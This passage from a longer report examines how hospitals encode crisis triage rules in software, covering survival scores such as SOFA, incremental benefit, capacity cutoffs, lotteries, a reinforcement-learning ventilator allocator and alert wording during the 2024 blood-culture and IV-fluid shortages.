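Two other studies found that many patients survived despite being ones these rules would have ranked last or refused a ventilator. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's guideline and White and Lo's to 40,439 past admissions. In the lowest tier, 39 per cent of patients survived to leave hospital under New York's guideline and 56 per cent under White and Lo's. *Modeling Outcomes Using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* applied criteria adapted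 from New York's to 205 patients who went on ventilators at three New York City hospitals in spring 2020. The criteria would have denied or withdrawn ventilation in 117 cases, and 28 of those patients lived. The criteria might still have saved lives overall, but only if the people who received those ventilators instead had benefited more from them.

### Adding age

Many states dropped age from their crisis standards in response to federal civil-rights guidance. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy survival forecasts lose without age. The researchers used the records of 7,660 adults on life support, including ventilators, drugs for shock and high levels of oxygen, at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022. They sampled the records so that nine in ten admissions involved COVID-19, as in a severe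 surge. They fitted their models on 12 hospitals around Chicago and tested them on 10 around St Louis.

In the St Louis hospitals, SOFA alone had an AUROC of 0.54. New York's three tiers had 0.51, which is barely better than tossing a coin. SOFA with age reached 0.62. (The paper's abstract gives 0.66, which is the Chicago figure.) The combined score is

SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 gets 13.1, and a 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 0 gets 13.5. The 30-year-old therefore ranks ahead, despite much worse organ failure. Age weighs this heavily partly because SOFA predicted so little in these patients.

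Hermsen and colleagues also checked calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A score can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for example if it predicts twice the true risk for everyone. For patients under 40, the model based on SOFA alone predicted that 13 per cent of episodes on life support would end in death, and 5 per cent did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14 per cent, and 31 per cent did. Adding age to the model corrected most of these errors, but it reduced the errors between racial groups without eliminating them.

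The revised SOFA score has a similar weakness. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested it on 64,015 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and found an AUROC of 0.77 overall, 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44, and 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. This score, too, predicted fewer deaths among older patients than occurred. These were general intensive-care patients, so the figures are not comparable with Raschke's.

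### The Colorado model

In March 2020, UCHealth, a system of 12 hospitals in Colorado, wanted a better forecast than SOFA in case it had to ration care. Sottile, Albers and colleagues (2021) built a model to provide one, which they describe in *Real-Time Electronic Health Record Mortality Prediction During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. It was meant for a triage team that the hospitals would call on if crisis standards took effect. A month after conceiving the model, they had it running in the live record system, where it recalculated every inpatient's risk of death every 15 minutes.

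The team had no time to develop a score from scratch and almost no local data on COVID-19, so they used stacking, which combines existing models. Each of six component models estimates a patient's risk of death from part of their record. A second-level model then weights the six risks by how much each helps the prediction. Using 82,087 earlier hospital stays that had included intensive or intermediate care, the team fitted the components on 40 per cent of the stays and the weights on another 40 per cent, and kept the rest for testing. The second-level model is an ordinary regression, so anyone can see how much each component contributes.

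They then followed 27,296 hospital stays between March and July 2020. Of these, 1,358 involved COVID-19, 1,480 involved a ventilator and 717 ended in death.

| Model | What it draws on | AUROC, all stays | AUROC, COVID-19 stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOFA | Failure of six organ systems | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| qSOFA | A quick version of SOFA | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| CURB-65 | Severity of pneumonia | 0.87 | 0.90 |
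| ARDS model | Risk of death in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Charlson Comorbidity Index | Long-term illnesses | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Laboratory model | Blood tests linked to severe COVID-19 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Stacked model | All six | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Across all stays, the stacked model performed better than each of its components. In patients with COVID-19, it did no better than CURB-65, an old pneumonia score, and slightly worse than the laboratory model. Sottile and colleagues write that a stacked model never performs worse than its best component, but this can be true only for patients like those whose data set the weights. The earlier stays all ended before Colorado reported its first case of COVID-19. When the team refitted the model on COVID-19 patients alone, its AUROC in that group rose to 0.95. They tested this version on a fifth of the 1,358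 stays, which would include only about 33 deaths at the group's average death rate.

*Potential and limitations of machine meta-learning (ensemble) methods for predicting COVID-19 mortality* reports that a stacked model built from the records of 10,897 COVID-19 inpatients in Brazil reached 0.826, and that its performance differed widely between hospitals. The Colorado figures may not hold in another health system either.

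On ethical advice, the Colorado team left out gender, race, disability and possible proxies for race, even where these might have improved accuracy. They used only the total from the Charlson index, so that no single diagnosis, such as diabetes, could stand in for poverty. But a stacked model also depends on the inputs to its components. In its standard form, CURB-65 gives a point for being 65 or older, and SOFA includes the consciousness test that Maryland adjusts for patients with quadriplegia. Checking such a model for excluded variables therefore means checking the inputs of every component.

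The model gives risk as a percentage from 1 to 99, with a confidence interval. Sottile and colleagues suggest that a triage team could treat patients whose intervals overlap as tied. This would give a program one way to apply Emanuel and colleagues' idea of "similar" prognoses, but the intervals shrink as a hospital collects more data. Two patients with risks of 40 and 42 per cent might therefore tie this year and not next year, even though the difference matters no more than before.

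No triage team ever used the COVID-19 mortality prediction model created by CU data scientists, but it was still running in the background two years later (Lapp, 2022, *How a COVID-19 Mortality Prediction Model Created by CU Data Scientists*). Tell Bennett, who led the work, cautioned against using it alone to decide any patient's treatment.

### Why 0.94 overstates the case

Much of the gap between the Colorado model's 0.94 and Raschke's 0.59 for SOFA comes from differences in the patients. Most people in hospital are in little danger. The Colorado model put 95.7 per cent of stays below a 10 per cent risk of death, and only 1 per cent of those patients died. If we pick one patient who died and one survivor from all 27,296 stays, the survivor will usually never have been very ill, so even a crude score can tell the two apart.

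The Colorado figures show how crude the AUROC can be. A score that records only whether a patient was ever on a ventilator would have an AUROC of 0.76. Of the 717 patients who died, 408 (57 per cent) had been on one, and of the 26,579 survivors, 25,507 (96 per cent) had not. For a yes-or-no score, the AUROC is the average of these two shares. Among the 1,480 patients who were on ventilators, however, everyone has the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the score can't help a triage team choose between them.

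The stacked model uses far more information than that, so it surely does better than 0.5 among ventilator patients, but how much better is unclear because the main results include no separate figure for them. A hospital should ask for that figure before using any such model under crisis standards of care.

Gershengorn, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Value of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score*, compared SOFA's accuracy in broader and narrower groups of patients, using 20,045 admissions to a Miami hospital system. Among patients with COVID-19, the AUROC was 0.835 for all admissions, 0.751 for those who entered intensive care and 0.713 for those who went on a ventilator. Among patients without COVID-19, it fell only from 0.810 for all admissions to 0.792 for those on a ventilator. A score can therefore remain useful in a narrower group, but for COVID-19, the disease that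 caused the shortage, SOFA lost a good part of its accuracy among the patients for whom a triage team would have needed it.

Gershengorn and colleagues point to another reason why the Colorado numbers are high. The Colorado team tested each forecast when the patient's SOFA score reached its peak for the whole stay. For a patient who died, that may have been shortly before death, when the outcome was easier to foresee. Clinicians at the bedside can't know whether today's score will be the peak.

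In live use, the model treats each patient's present state as the worst they will reach, so it underestimates the risk of death. Sottile and colleagues regard this as cautious because it makes patients less likely to lose care too early. It would protect patients if the hospital compared each one with a fixed threshold, but a triage team ranks patients against each other, so understating everyone's risk equally would protect nobody. The errors are also unlikely to be equal, because a patient on the first day of a worsening illness would look better than they should and could move ahead of someone who is already past the worst.

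The same caution applies to the learned models that emergency departments use in ordinary times. In a meta-analysis, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI triage and remote triage. They pooled four studies in which a model used information available early in an adult's emergency visit to predict whether the patient would deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled AUROC was 0.874, and they estimated that a new study would probably find an AUROC between 0.803 and 0.922. In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models' AUROCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative's.

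This is a good result for sorting a mixed crowd of patients, some of whom have minor complaints. Ashour and El-Banna warn that it does not show better decisions at the thresholds hospitals use, or better outcomes for patients, and that few of the studies properly tested calibration or tested the model at other hospitals. They also projected, under stated assumptions, that AI triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits while wrongly escalating 45 to 120 more patients. That could well be a good trade when there are beds to spare, but during a shortage some of those extra patients would take beds that others need to survive.

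### Prognosis and incremental benefit

All the scores so far estimate prognosis, the chance of survival with normal care. A triage team that wants to save the most lives needs the incremental benefit instead, as in the earlier example of four patients and one bed. Even a perfect forecast of death would therefore not determine who should get the ventilator.

Suppose there is one ventilator for two patients. Patient A has a 0.8 probability of surviving with it and 0.6 without it, and patient B has a 0.5 probability with it and 0.05 without it.

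| Who gets the ventilator | A's chance | B's chance | Expected survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| A, who has the better prognosis | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| B, who gains more | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Ranking by prognosis gives the machine to A, who will probably live with or without it, whereas ranking by benefit gives it to B, who will almost certainly die without it. Choosing B over A saves, on average, one more life for every four such choices.

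Ranking patients by prognosis is defensible if none of them can survive without a ventilator, because the benefit is then the chance of surviving on one, and ranking by benefit gives the same order. Planners who wrote rules for ventilators often had such patients in mind. The assumption is close to the truth for a patient who cannot breathe at all, but less safe for patients whom doctors could keep on a lesser form of support. In the Colorado data, 341 of the 1,358 COVID-19 stays involved high-flow oxygen through the nose and 239 involved a ventilator, so at least some patients had an intermediate option. The alternative to an intensive-care bed is a bed on a ward, where many patients survive.

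In the example, A should come first only if A's chance of survival without the ventilator is below 0.35, because only then would A gain more from it than B, who gains 0.45. The choice therefore depends on a number that neither SOFA nor the Colorado model estimates.

Some triage rules roughly account for how much patients would benefit from treatment. CommonSpirit Health's *Crisis Response Guidelines for Hospital and ICU Triage Allocation* (2020) give the highest priority to patients with SOFA scores of 1 to 9, as the most likely to survive with treatment. Patients with a score of 0 are grouped separately, as the most likely to survive without it. This keeps the healthiest patients from taking the beds, but a patient with a score of 1 still ranks ahead of one with a score of 10, who may have far more to gain. The bands also omit a score of exactly 15, so a program using them would have to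 assign that score to a band.

The case for adding age has a similar gap. Hermsen and colleagues conclude that leaving age out is biased against younger patients, who they say are more likely to benefit from life support. Their data show that younger patients on life support are more likely to survive. But some of those patients were on high-flow or face-mask oxygen, and the study can't show how many would have survived with less. If many would have, a rule that favours the young could give scarce treatment to people who need it least. Equally, young patients might gain the most, because their bodies can recover if a machine keeps them alive for a week.

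How long each patient needs a ventilator also matters. In Colorado, ventilated patients with COVID-19 stayed on the ventilator for 8.7 days on average, against 3.0 days for other patients. Suppose B has COVID-19, A does not, and more patients like A are waiting. Nearly three patients like A could use the ventilator one after another in the time B would need it, and they would gain 0.2 each, or almost 0.6 in total, compared with B's 0.45. When the queue is long, a team that wants to save the most lives should therefore compare the gain per day on the ventilator, which puts A first again, although B still comes first when there is no queue.

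### Why records rarely show benefit

A hospital's records show each patient's outcome with a ventilator or without one, but not both. To estimate the benefit, an analyst has to compare patients who got a ventilator with similar patients who did not. In ordinary times the second group is almost empty, because nearly everyone who needs a ventilator gets one. None of the 22 hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study ran out of ventilators.

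In the Colorado data, 27.6 per cent of the patients who went on a ventilator died, against 1.2 per cent of the rest, because doctors put the sickest patients on ventilators. A model that did not account for this would estimate that ventilators make death 23 times more likely. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and an analyst can correct for it only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choice. A doctor may have acted on how exhausted a patient looked, which no laboratory value captures.

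Some very sick patients do go without a ventilator, usually because they or their families have chosen comfort care. Comparing them with ventilated patients would introduce the opposite error, making ventilators seem to save more lives than they do, because many of them were already close to death and their care was aimed at comfort rather than survival.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose that of 200 past patients who closely resemble B, 198 went on a ventilator and 99 of those survived. Survival with treatment can then be estimated fairly precisely at 50 per cent. If one of the two patients who were not ventilated survived, the estimate for survival without treatment is also 50 per cent, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 99 per cent. A learned model will still produce an estimate for such a patient by extrapolating from people who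 were less sick, and the display might not indicate this.

A hospital can test predictions of death against the deaths that followed, but it can't test predictions of benefit in the same way because it never observes how much any one patient benefited. Even a high AUROC for death is no evidence that a model correctly ranks patients by how much they would benefit.

Randomised trials would solve this, but doctors cannot ethically withhold an available ventilator from someone who will probably die without it. They could run trials where they are unsure whether a treatment helps, for example by comparing early with late ventilation. Analysts can also look for patients whose treatment depended on chance, such as whether the unit was full on the night they arrived. Both methods mainly yield evidence about patients for whom either choice was reasonable, and much less about someone like B, whom every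 doctor would have treated.

For such patients, a triage team has to rely partly on clinical judgement about what would happen without the ventilator. Software can show how much the decision depends on that judgement. It could display both patients' chances of survival on the ventilator instead of ranking A above B on prognosis alone. It could also state that, if B has almost no chance without the ventilator, A should come first only if A's chance without it is below about 35 per cent. An experienced intensive-care doctor may not know whether A's chance without the ventilator is 50 or 70 per cent, but may be confident that it is above 35, which would put B first.

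## Writing the crisis rule into the software

Once a hospital has an allocation rule and a forecast, it can change five parts of its decision support: the options the software offers, the alert threshold, the ranking of patients, the objective a model is trained on, and the wording on the screen. The options are a sensible place to start, because a hospital that uses less of a scarce item may never have to choose between patients.

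### Options and defaults

During two shortages in 2024, American hospitals cut their use of the scarce supplies partly by changing their electronic health record systems. In June, a manufacturer warned that it was running short of the bottles in which laboratories grow bacteria from a patient's blood. In September, Hurricane Helene damaged a factory in North Carolina that supplied about 60 per cent of the country's intravenous fluids.

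*Leveraging the electronic health records to mitigate the effects* (Miner, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to blood culture orders at ECU Health, a system with nine rural hospitals in North Carolina. On 18 July 2024, staff cut the standard order from four bottles to one and restricted repeat orders for 48 hours. On 29 July, they added an alert that listed good reasons for taking a culture and included an option to cancel the order.

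| Stage | Bottles used per day |
| --- | --- |
| Before the shortage | 300–400 |
| After messages from managers | About 250 |
| After the change to the standard order | About 80 |
| After the alert | 50–75 |

The new standard order had most of the effect, since it applied to nearly every culture without anyone having to persuade a doctor. Clinicians also cancelled 16 per cent of blood culture orders when they saw the alert, and someone went ahead with a culture within the hour in only 3 per cent of those cases.

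Hospitals saved fluids in similar ways. Johnson, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage*, studied 15,847 admissions to the University of Utah Hospital. Within about two weeks of the hurricane, staff had removed preselected fluids from the order sets and added an alert for patients who could eat or were on a very slow drip. Use fell from 5.5 to 3.5 bags per admission. *A Systems-based Emergency Department Intervention to Conserve Intravenous Fluids* describes a department that tried teaching, then new protocols, then an alert with an order set for oral rehydration. Its daily use fell from 56.3 to 24.8 litres. The biggest drop came in the last stage, although that stage lasted longest. Nahass (2025), in *How to manage an intravenous fluid shortage crisis*, reports a peak reduction of 44 per cent across 12 hospitals.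 Butt, Kressel and Haines (2024), in *Rapid Implementation of a Clinical Decision-support Workflow*, report that weekly use of culture bottles fell by nearly 30 per cent.

The hospitals found little harm to patients, but their studies could have missed some. At the University of Illinois Hospital, weekly culture orders fell from 636 to 259 after staff added an alert and stopped nurses from ordering cultures automatically after a sepsis warning (Cohen Yatziv, Mena Lora and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons learned from a diagnostic stewardship intervention*). About 19 per cent of sepsis patients died both before and after these changes, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. In Utah, mortality did not change significantly, while the odds of acute kidney injury rose by about a tenth. Nahass found no significant change in either. At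 ECU Health, the share of cultures that grew bacteria hardly changed, but that measure leaves out any infections in patients whose cultures doctors cancelled. ECU staff later softened the alert because it may have discouraged some doctors from ordering cultures that their patients needed.

A default can also fail by treating different patients alike. The Utah alert ran for seven weeks before staff excluded intensive-care patients and people with diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency that doctors treat with large amounts of fluid. Restrictions can also shift demand. Ladines-Lim, Cressman and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes Associated with the 2024 Blood Culture Shortage*, found that a limit of one culture set per patient per day at Penn Medicine seemed to shift testing towards inpatients and the system's flagship hospital. *Rapid Diagnostic Stewardship and Blood Culture Use in a Pediatric Medical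 Center* describes a firmer limit at a children's hospital, where the software blocked repeat cultures within 48 hours. Doctors had one extra culture a week to use at their discretion, and the on-call microbiologist could approve more.

These savings were possible because hospitals had been using more than their patients needed. For example, a patient who can drink may do just as well without a drip. Changing an order set cannot reduce the need for ventilators among patients whose lungs have failed.

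### The capacity threshold

When conserving resources is no longer enough, the software has to recommend treatment for fewer patients. In the earlier example of four patients and one bed, raising the threshold on predicted risk selected the patient with the least to gain. The threshold should therefore apply to incremental benefit and be set so that the number of patients recommended for treatment matches the number of places.

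Let bᵢ be the incremental benefit for patient i, let aᵢ be 1 if that patient gets a place and 0 if not, and let C be the number of places. A hospital that wants to save the most lives should choose the a's that maximise

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ, subject to a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ C

If a plan treats one patient and leaves out another who would gain more, swapping the two increases the total and takes up no extra place. The best plan therefore contains no such pair. Everyone it treats gains at least as much as everyone it leaves out, so a single cutoff, τ, separates them:

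treat patient i only if bᵢ > τ

The cutoff, τ, is the benefit that treatment would give the first patient in the ranking who has to go without it. If there is room for everyone who would benefit, τ is zero, and the rule becomes the usual one of treating anyone the treatment would help.

Take five patients with benefits of 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Places | Benefits of the patients treated | Expected lives saved | Cutoff |
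| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | All five | 1.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.35 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

When the hospital goes from three places to two, the cutoff rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and the patient with a benefit of 0.30 no longer gets one, although nothing about that patient has changed. The cutoff is also the expected number of lives that one more place would save. With two places, borrowing a third ventilator would save an expected 0.30 lives, and with one place, borrowing a second would save 0.40. Software that displayed this figure would give managers a reason to keep looking for beds elsewhere.

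The rule needs a tiebreaker for patients with equal expected benefits. Montoya, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule*, applied the rule to a Kenyan trial in which people with HIV received small payments for keeping clinic appointments. Their model sorted 1,189 participants into eight groups, all with a predicted benefit. If there were money for only 90 per cent of participants, the seven groups with the most to gain would account for 78.3 per cent, leaving payments for another 11.7 per cent. The last group made up 21.7 per cent of participants, so a lottery would give each person in it a 54 per cent chance of being paid. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) describes the same combination of a cutoff and a lottery. But the Kenyan results gave little reason to think that choosing people by predicted benefit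 would work better than choosing them at random, because the predictions did not differ enough. A cutoff is worth using only if patients differ in how much they benefit and the model can predict those differences.

The derivation treats estimates of benefit as exact, but hospitals rarely have good estimates for patients who need a ventilator. *Optimal treatment assignment rules under capacity constraints* (2025) proves that, under a capacity limit, a Bayesian rule that averages over the uncertainty is optimal in some cases where plugging the estimates directly into the rule is not.

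The derivation also assumes that all five patients are present at once. Suppose there are two beds and the patients arrive in the order 0.20, 0.30, 0.10, 0.45, 0.40. A hospital that admits the first two saves 0.50 expected lives, while one that admits only patients above 0.30 saves 0.85. But if the last two patients never come, the second hospital has turned away three patients while both beds stayed empty. A cutoff applied as patients arrive therefore depends on a forecast of who will arrive and on how long staff are willing to keep a bed free.

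### Points, tiers and lotteries

Most crisis plans use a rougher version of the moving cutoff. An earlier version of the University of Pittsburgh's model policy (2020) keeps every patient eligible, and supply determines how far down the priority order treatment goes. Under Kaiser Permanente's *Crisis Standards Summary* (2021), staff work out each day how many priority groups can receive critical care and then break ties within groups.

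Wider priority groups produce more ties. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, New York's rule put 77 per cent of admissions in the highest tier, 14 per cent in the middle and 9 per cent in the lowest. If 100 such patients needed ventilators and only 60 were available, the 77 in the top tier would enter a lottery with a 78 per cent chance each, and the other 23 would get no ventilator. A patient with a SOFA score of 0 would have the same chance as one with a score of 6. This is reasonable unless the difference in their scores reliably predicts a difference in survival, in which case the lottery is wasteful.

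A point system draws more distinctions and needs fewer lotteries, and a doctor or a patient's family can still check the sum. But whoever sets the points also decides how much each factor counts relative to the others. In 2021, for example, Maryland's rule gave 1 to 4 points for the SOFA score and 3 more if another illness made death within a year likely. Because the illness added 3 points instead of 2, a patient with such an illness and a SOFA score of 5 tied with a patient who had a score of 15 and no such illness.

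Programmers also have to settle questions that the written rules leave open. The same comparison found that New York's guideline, as published, put a SOFA score of 7 in no category. The researchers put it in the top tier. They also had to choose between the first measurements of the day and the worst ones, and the choice changed the score for 60 per cent of admissions. They counted missing test results as normal, as did *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*. This is common practice, but under a rule that favours low scores, a patient can move up the list because a blood test was not done. Software should at least show which parts of a score are based on missing data.

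Sometimes an ethical improvement makes a rule harder to encode. After White and Lo removed the lists of diagnoses from their framework, the researchers testing it judged the new version too difficult to program, so they used the old one. They noted that guidelines based on the new version, such as Colorado's, had gone back to naming specific diagnoses so that staff could apply them.

The score may not match the stated principle either. Doctors Hospital of Riverside's *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021) says allocation should depend on incremental benefit, the difference a resource would make to survival. But the hospital's allocation score measures prognosis, by combining SOFA with illnesses that make short-term survival unlikely. Software that encodes the score faithfully will therefore depart from the principle.

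If the program reruns a lottery each time someone opens the page, a doctor can keep reloading until the patient they prefer wins. The program should draw once for each allocation decision and keep a record of the draw.

### Training a model to allocate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to allocate ventilators, instead of ranking patients by a written formula. In reinforcement learning, a program makes decisions in a simulation, receives a reward or penalty for the results, and gradually changes its decisions to collect more reward. The designers write the reward, and the model learns the allocation rule during training.

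Each simulated day, the program receives a description of the whole unit, called the state. It contains each patient's condition, drawn from 38 items such as vital signs, SOFA components and long-term illnesses, and whether the patient is already on a ventilator. It also includes running totals of how many Black, White, Asian and Hispanic patients have needed a ventilator and how many have received one. The program then decides whether to ventilate the patient in each bed. It can't use more ventilators than the hospital has, and in the main version it can't take one away from a patient who still needs it.

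The simulation replays the records of real patients who had been on ventilators. If the program gives a patient a ventilator, that patient's recorded course continues to the next day. If not, the patient dies. With the weights that Li and colleagues chose, the reward for each day is

survivors − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − 1,000 × D

where D measures how far the racial and ethnic mix of the patients who got ventilators differs from the mix of those who needed them. It is zero when the two are the same. (The paper's formula adds this last term, but the text calls it a penalty, so it has to be subtracted.)

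A standard network for this task, a Q-network, estimates the total future reward of every possible decision. With 100 beds there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of ventilated and unventilated patients, far too many to evaluate. Li and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It can process a group of patients in any order, and the value it assigns to one patient can depend on the others. For each patient, it estimates the future reward with a ventilator and without one. Patients already on ventilators keep them, and the free machines go to the new patients with the largest difference between the two estimates. This rule is the capacity threshold with a learned estimate of long-run reward in place of incremental benefit.

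Li and colleagues trained the program on 5,455 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 5,271 later ones from the same health system. The table shows the results with 40 ventilators, when demand on the busiest day was 85. Survival is scaled so that 0 means nobody survives and 100 per cent means as many people survive as with no shortage. The equality column shows the lowest chance of getting a ventilator in any group divided by the highest.

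| Rule | Survival | Equality between groups | Black patients ventilated | White patients ventilated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 75.2% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| SOFA tiers with a lottery | 80.9% | 92.4% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| Points, with age breaking ties | 82.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| Learned, no fairness penalty | 84.8% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Learned, with fairness penalty | 85.4% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

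The learned rule with the fairness penalty saved more lives than the point system and treated the groups more equally. Part of the gain in survival probably came from faster turnover of ventilators, since 81.9 per cent of all patients received one under the learned rule, against 78.3 per cent under the point system. A version trained only on the first three months of the pandemic still reached 83.7 per cent survival, which is encouraging for hospitals with little data on a new disease.

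Whether to reassign ventilators between patients is an older ethical question than which algorithm to use, and it made more difference to survival. When Li and colleagues let every rule reassign ventilators daily, survival under the point system rose from 82.0 to 88.5 per cent, almost twice the gain from replacing the point system with the learned rule.

### The ethical choices in the weights

Li and colleagues' reward counts each survivor as 1, whatever their age or life expectancy, so it follows the principle of saving the most lives. The principle behind the reward's other numbers is less obvious.

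The penalty of 0.1 points per ventilator per day favours patients who recover quickly. Each survivor adds 1 point and each refused patient subtracts 1, so 20 days on a ventilator would cancel out the 2-point difference. In the data, Black patients spent an average of 5.9 days on a ventilator and White patients 4.3, so the penalty is larger on average for Black patients.

The program also gives each future day's reward 95 per cent of the weight of the previous day's. Engineers routinely use such a discount to make training work, but here it means that the penalty for a death after two weeks on a ventilator is about half the penalty for an immediate death. The program can therefore improve its score by postponing deaths that it can't prevent.

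The weight on unequal treatment is 1,000, but D is usually tiny. If Black patients make up 15 per cent of those who need a ventilator and 14 per cent of those who get one, with everyone else counted as a single group, the penalty is about 0.4 points a day. If their share of the ventilators falls to 12 per cent, the penalty is about 4 points, as much as if two patients had died instead of surviving. Li and colleagues tried a range of weights and chose the one just before survival began to fall, which in effect gave as much equality as possible without losing lives in the simulation. A community might want more equality than that, or might object to using patients' race at all, but it could not debate the choice unless someone explained the weight in terms like these.

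The assumption that unventilated patients die has a larger effect than any of the weights. It sets everyone's chance of survival without a ventilator to zero, so prognosis and incremental benefit become the same. Li and colleagues say the assumption may be too pessimistic, and they tested death rates from 100 per cent down to 10, each applied equally to every unventilated patient. The learned rule outperformed the point system at every rate, but its lead shrank from 2.1 percentage points to 0.2. These tests leave out the hardest case, in which some patients are much more likely than others to survive without a ventilator. A program trained without such differences cannot learn to give the ventilator to the patient who would die without it.

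The learned rule is also hard to use. Li and colleagues had to train 85 separate networks, one for each number of ventilators. Because the networks were trained independently, a patient who would get a ventilator when there are 40 might not get one when there are 41. A family that wants to appeal also can't check a transformer's output by hand, as it could a SOFA score.

### The wording on the screen

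Software can present the same ranking as an instruction ("do not admit") or as a description ("third of five under the crisis rule; two beds free"). Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this difference in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. The 438 clinicians in the study read about men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some saw advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men.

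When the biased model's advice was worded as an instruction, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about one and a half times as high for Black men as for white men, and about one and a half times as high for Muslim men as for other men. When the advice only flagged a risk of violence, the odds did not differ significantly by race or religion. But descriptive wording also weakened good advice. An unbiased model's instruction to call the police multiplied the odds of a call by 2.74, and its flag by only 1.57. Clinicians in a web survey about the police may not behave like a triage team, but a crisis tool would involve the same trade-off between limiting the harm from biased advice and getting good advice followed. Hospitals adopt a common rule so that a patient's care doesn't depend on which doctor they get, and wording that is easy to ignore brings back some of that variation.

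Explaining the shortage also affects what doctors do. Fierce Healthcare's *'We can't do this alone'* reports that during the fluid shortage, Inova, a health system, showed the message "IV Fluids continue to experience a SEVERE shortage" and suggested other ways to give drugs. *Riding the Storm* (Linfield, Carlton and colleagues, 2026) reports on an existing alert at Stanford that recommended switching from intravenous drugs to oral ones. Doctors accepted it 25 per cent of the time before the shortage and 32 per cent once the record system also displayed shortage notices. Acceptance fell to 26 per cent after staff took down the notice on the sign-in page, although a banner elsewhere stayed up for a few more weeks.

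Stating the reason for a triage recommendation is also a matter of honesty. "Intensive care not indicated" suggests that the patient would not benefit. If the patient would benefit but others would benefit more, the software should display that reason, because the doctor has to explain the decision to the family and may need to look for a bed elsewhere.

### A crisis mode or continuous adjustment

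A hospital can build all these changes into a crisis mode in advance and switch it on when needed. Or it can have the software continuously adjust its defaults and cutoffs to the number of free beds and the supplies in stock.

The main argument for a separate mode is that people can examine it before any patient's life depends on it. Clinicians can practise with it, disability advocates can object to it, and everyone knows which rule applied on a given day. A mode can also run silently, without guiding care. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* reports that two Miami hospitals calculated daily priority scores for patients in the summer of 2020 to test whether their crisis policy was workable. Doctors Hospital of Riverside recommends scoring patients before resources run out, so that the scores are ready when triage begins.

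The weakness of a separate crisis mode is the rule for switching it on. In the New York simulation, triage began when demand passed 95 per cent of the hospital system's 263 ventilators, or 250 patients. With such a trigger, two identical patients who arrive an hour apart can fall under different rules. A switch that waits for a formal declaration may also come too late, as it would have for the dialysis patients of 2020.

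Continuous adjustment suits shortages that build up gradually. The capacity threshold rises as places fill and returns to zero when there is room for everyone, so nobody has to remember to switch it off. ECU Health made a similar adjustment by hand in November 2024, when it allowed a second culture bottle per order as its stocks recovered.

But in the model by Echenique and colleagues, the best policy switches abruptly at a tipping point even though the weight on the worst-off patients changes gradually. In the earlier example with 100 patients, 18 of them weak, the policy switches at 44 ventilators, from putting weak patients first at 45 to putting strong patients first at 43. Patients would face as sharp a change as under a declared crisis mode, but with no announcement. With continuous adjustment, a hospital could also start rationing care without anyone having decided that it should.

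Some crisis software can be built quickly, which weakens speed as an argument for building in advance. UNC Health (2024) had an oral rehydration pathway running in its record system six and a half hours after its leaders approved the work. But that pathway offered an alternative treatment and did not rank patients. The Colorado mortality model took a month and produced only a forecast, with no allocation rule.

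Defaults, substitutes and shortage notices can adjust continuously as supplies change, because a doctor can override them and small errors rarely do patients much harm. Ranking patients against each other belongs in a pre-built mode that an authorized person has to switch on. Within that mode, the cutoff can still change with the number of places, as it does in Kaiser Permanente's plan.

Limits on supplies and triage rankings should also end differently. In three emergency departments, orders for large infusions fell by 22.9 per cent during the fluid shortage and stayed 5.5 per cent lower afterwards, according to *Impact of Emergency Department Intravenous-Fluid Conservation Strategies During a National Shortage*. Cohen Yatziv and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep some of their limits on blood cultures permanently, since many of the earlier tests were unnecessary. A triage ranking has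 no use after a shortage, and Doctors Hospital of Riverside requires staff to suspend it as soon as the shortage ends.

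## Testing a crisis rule in simulation

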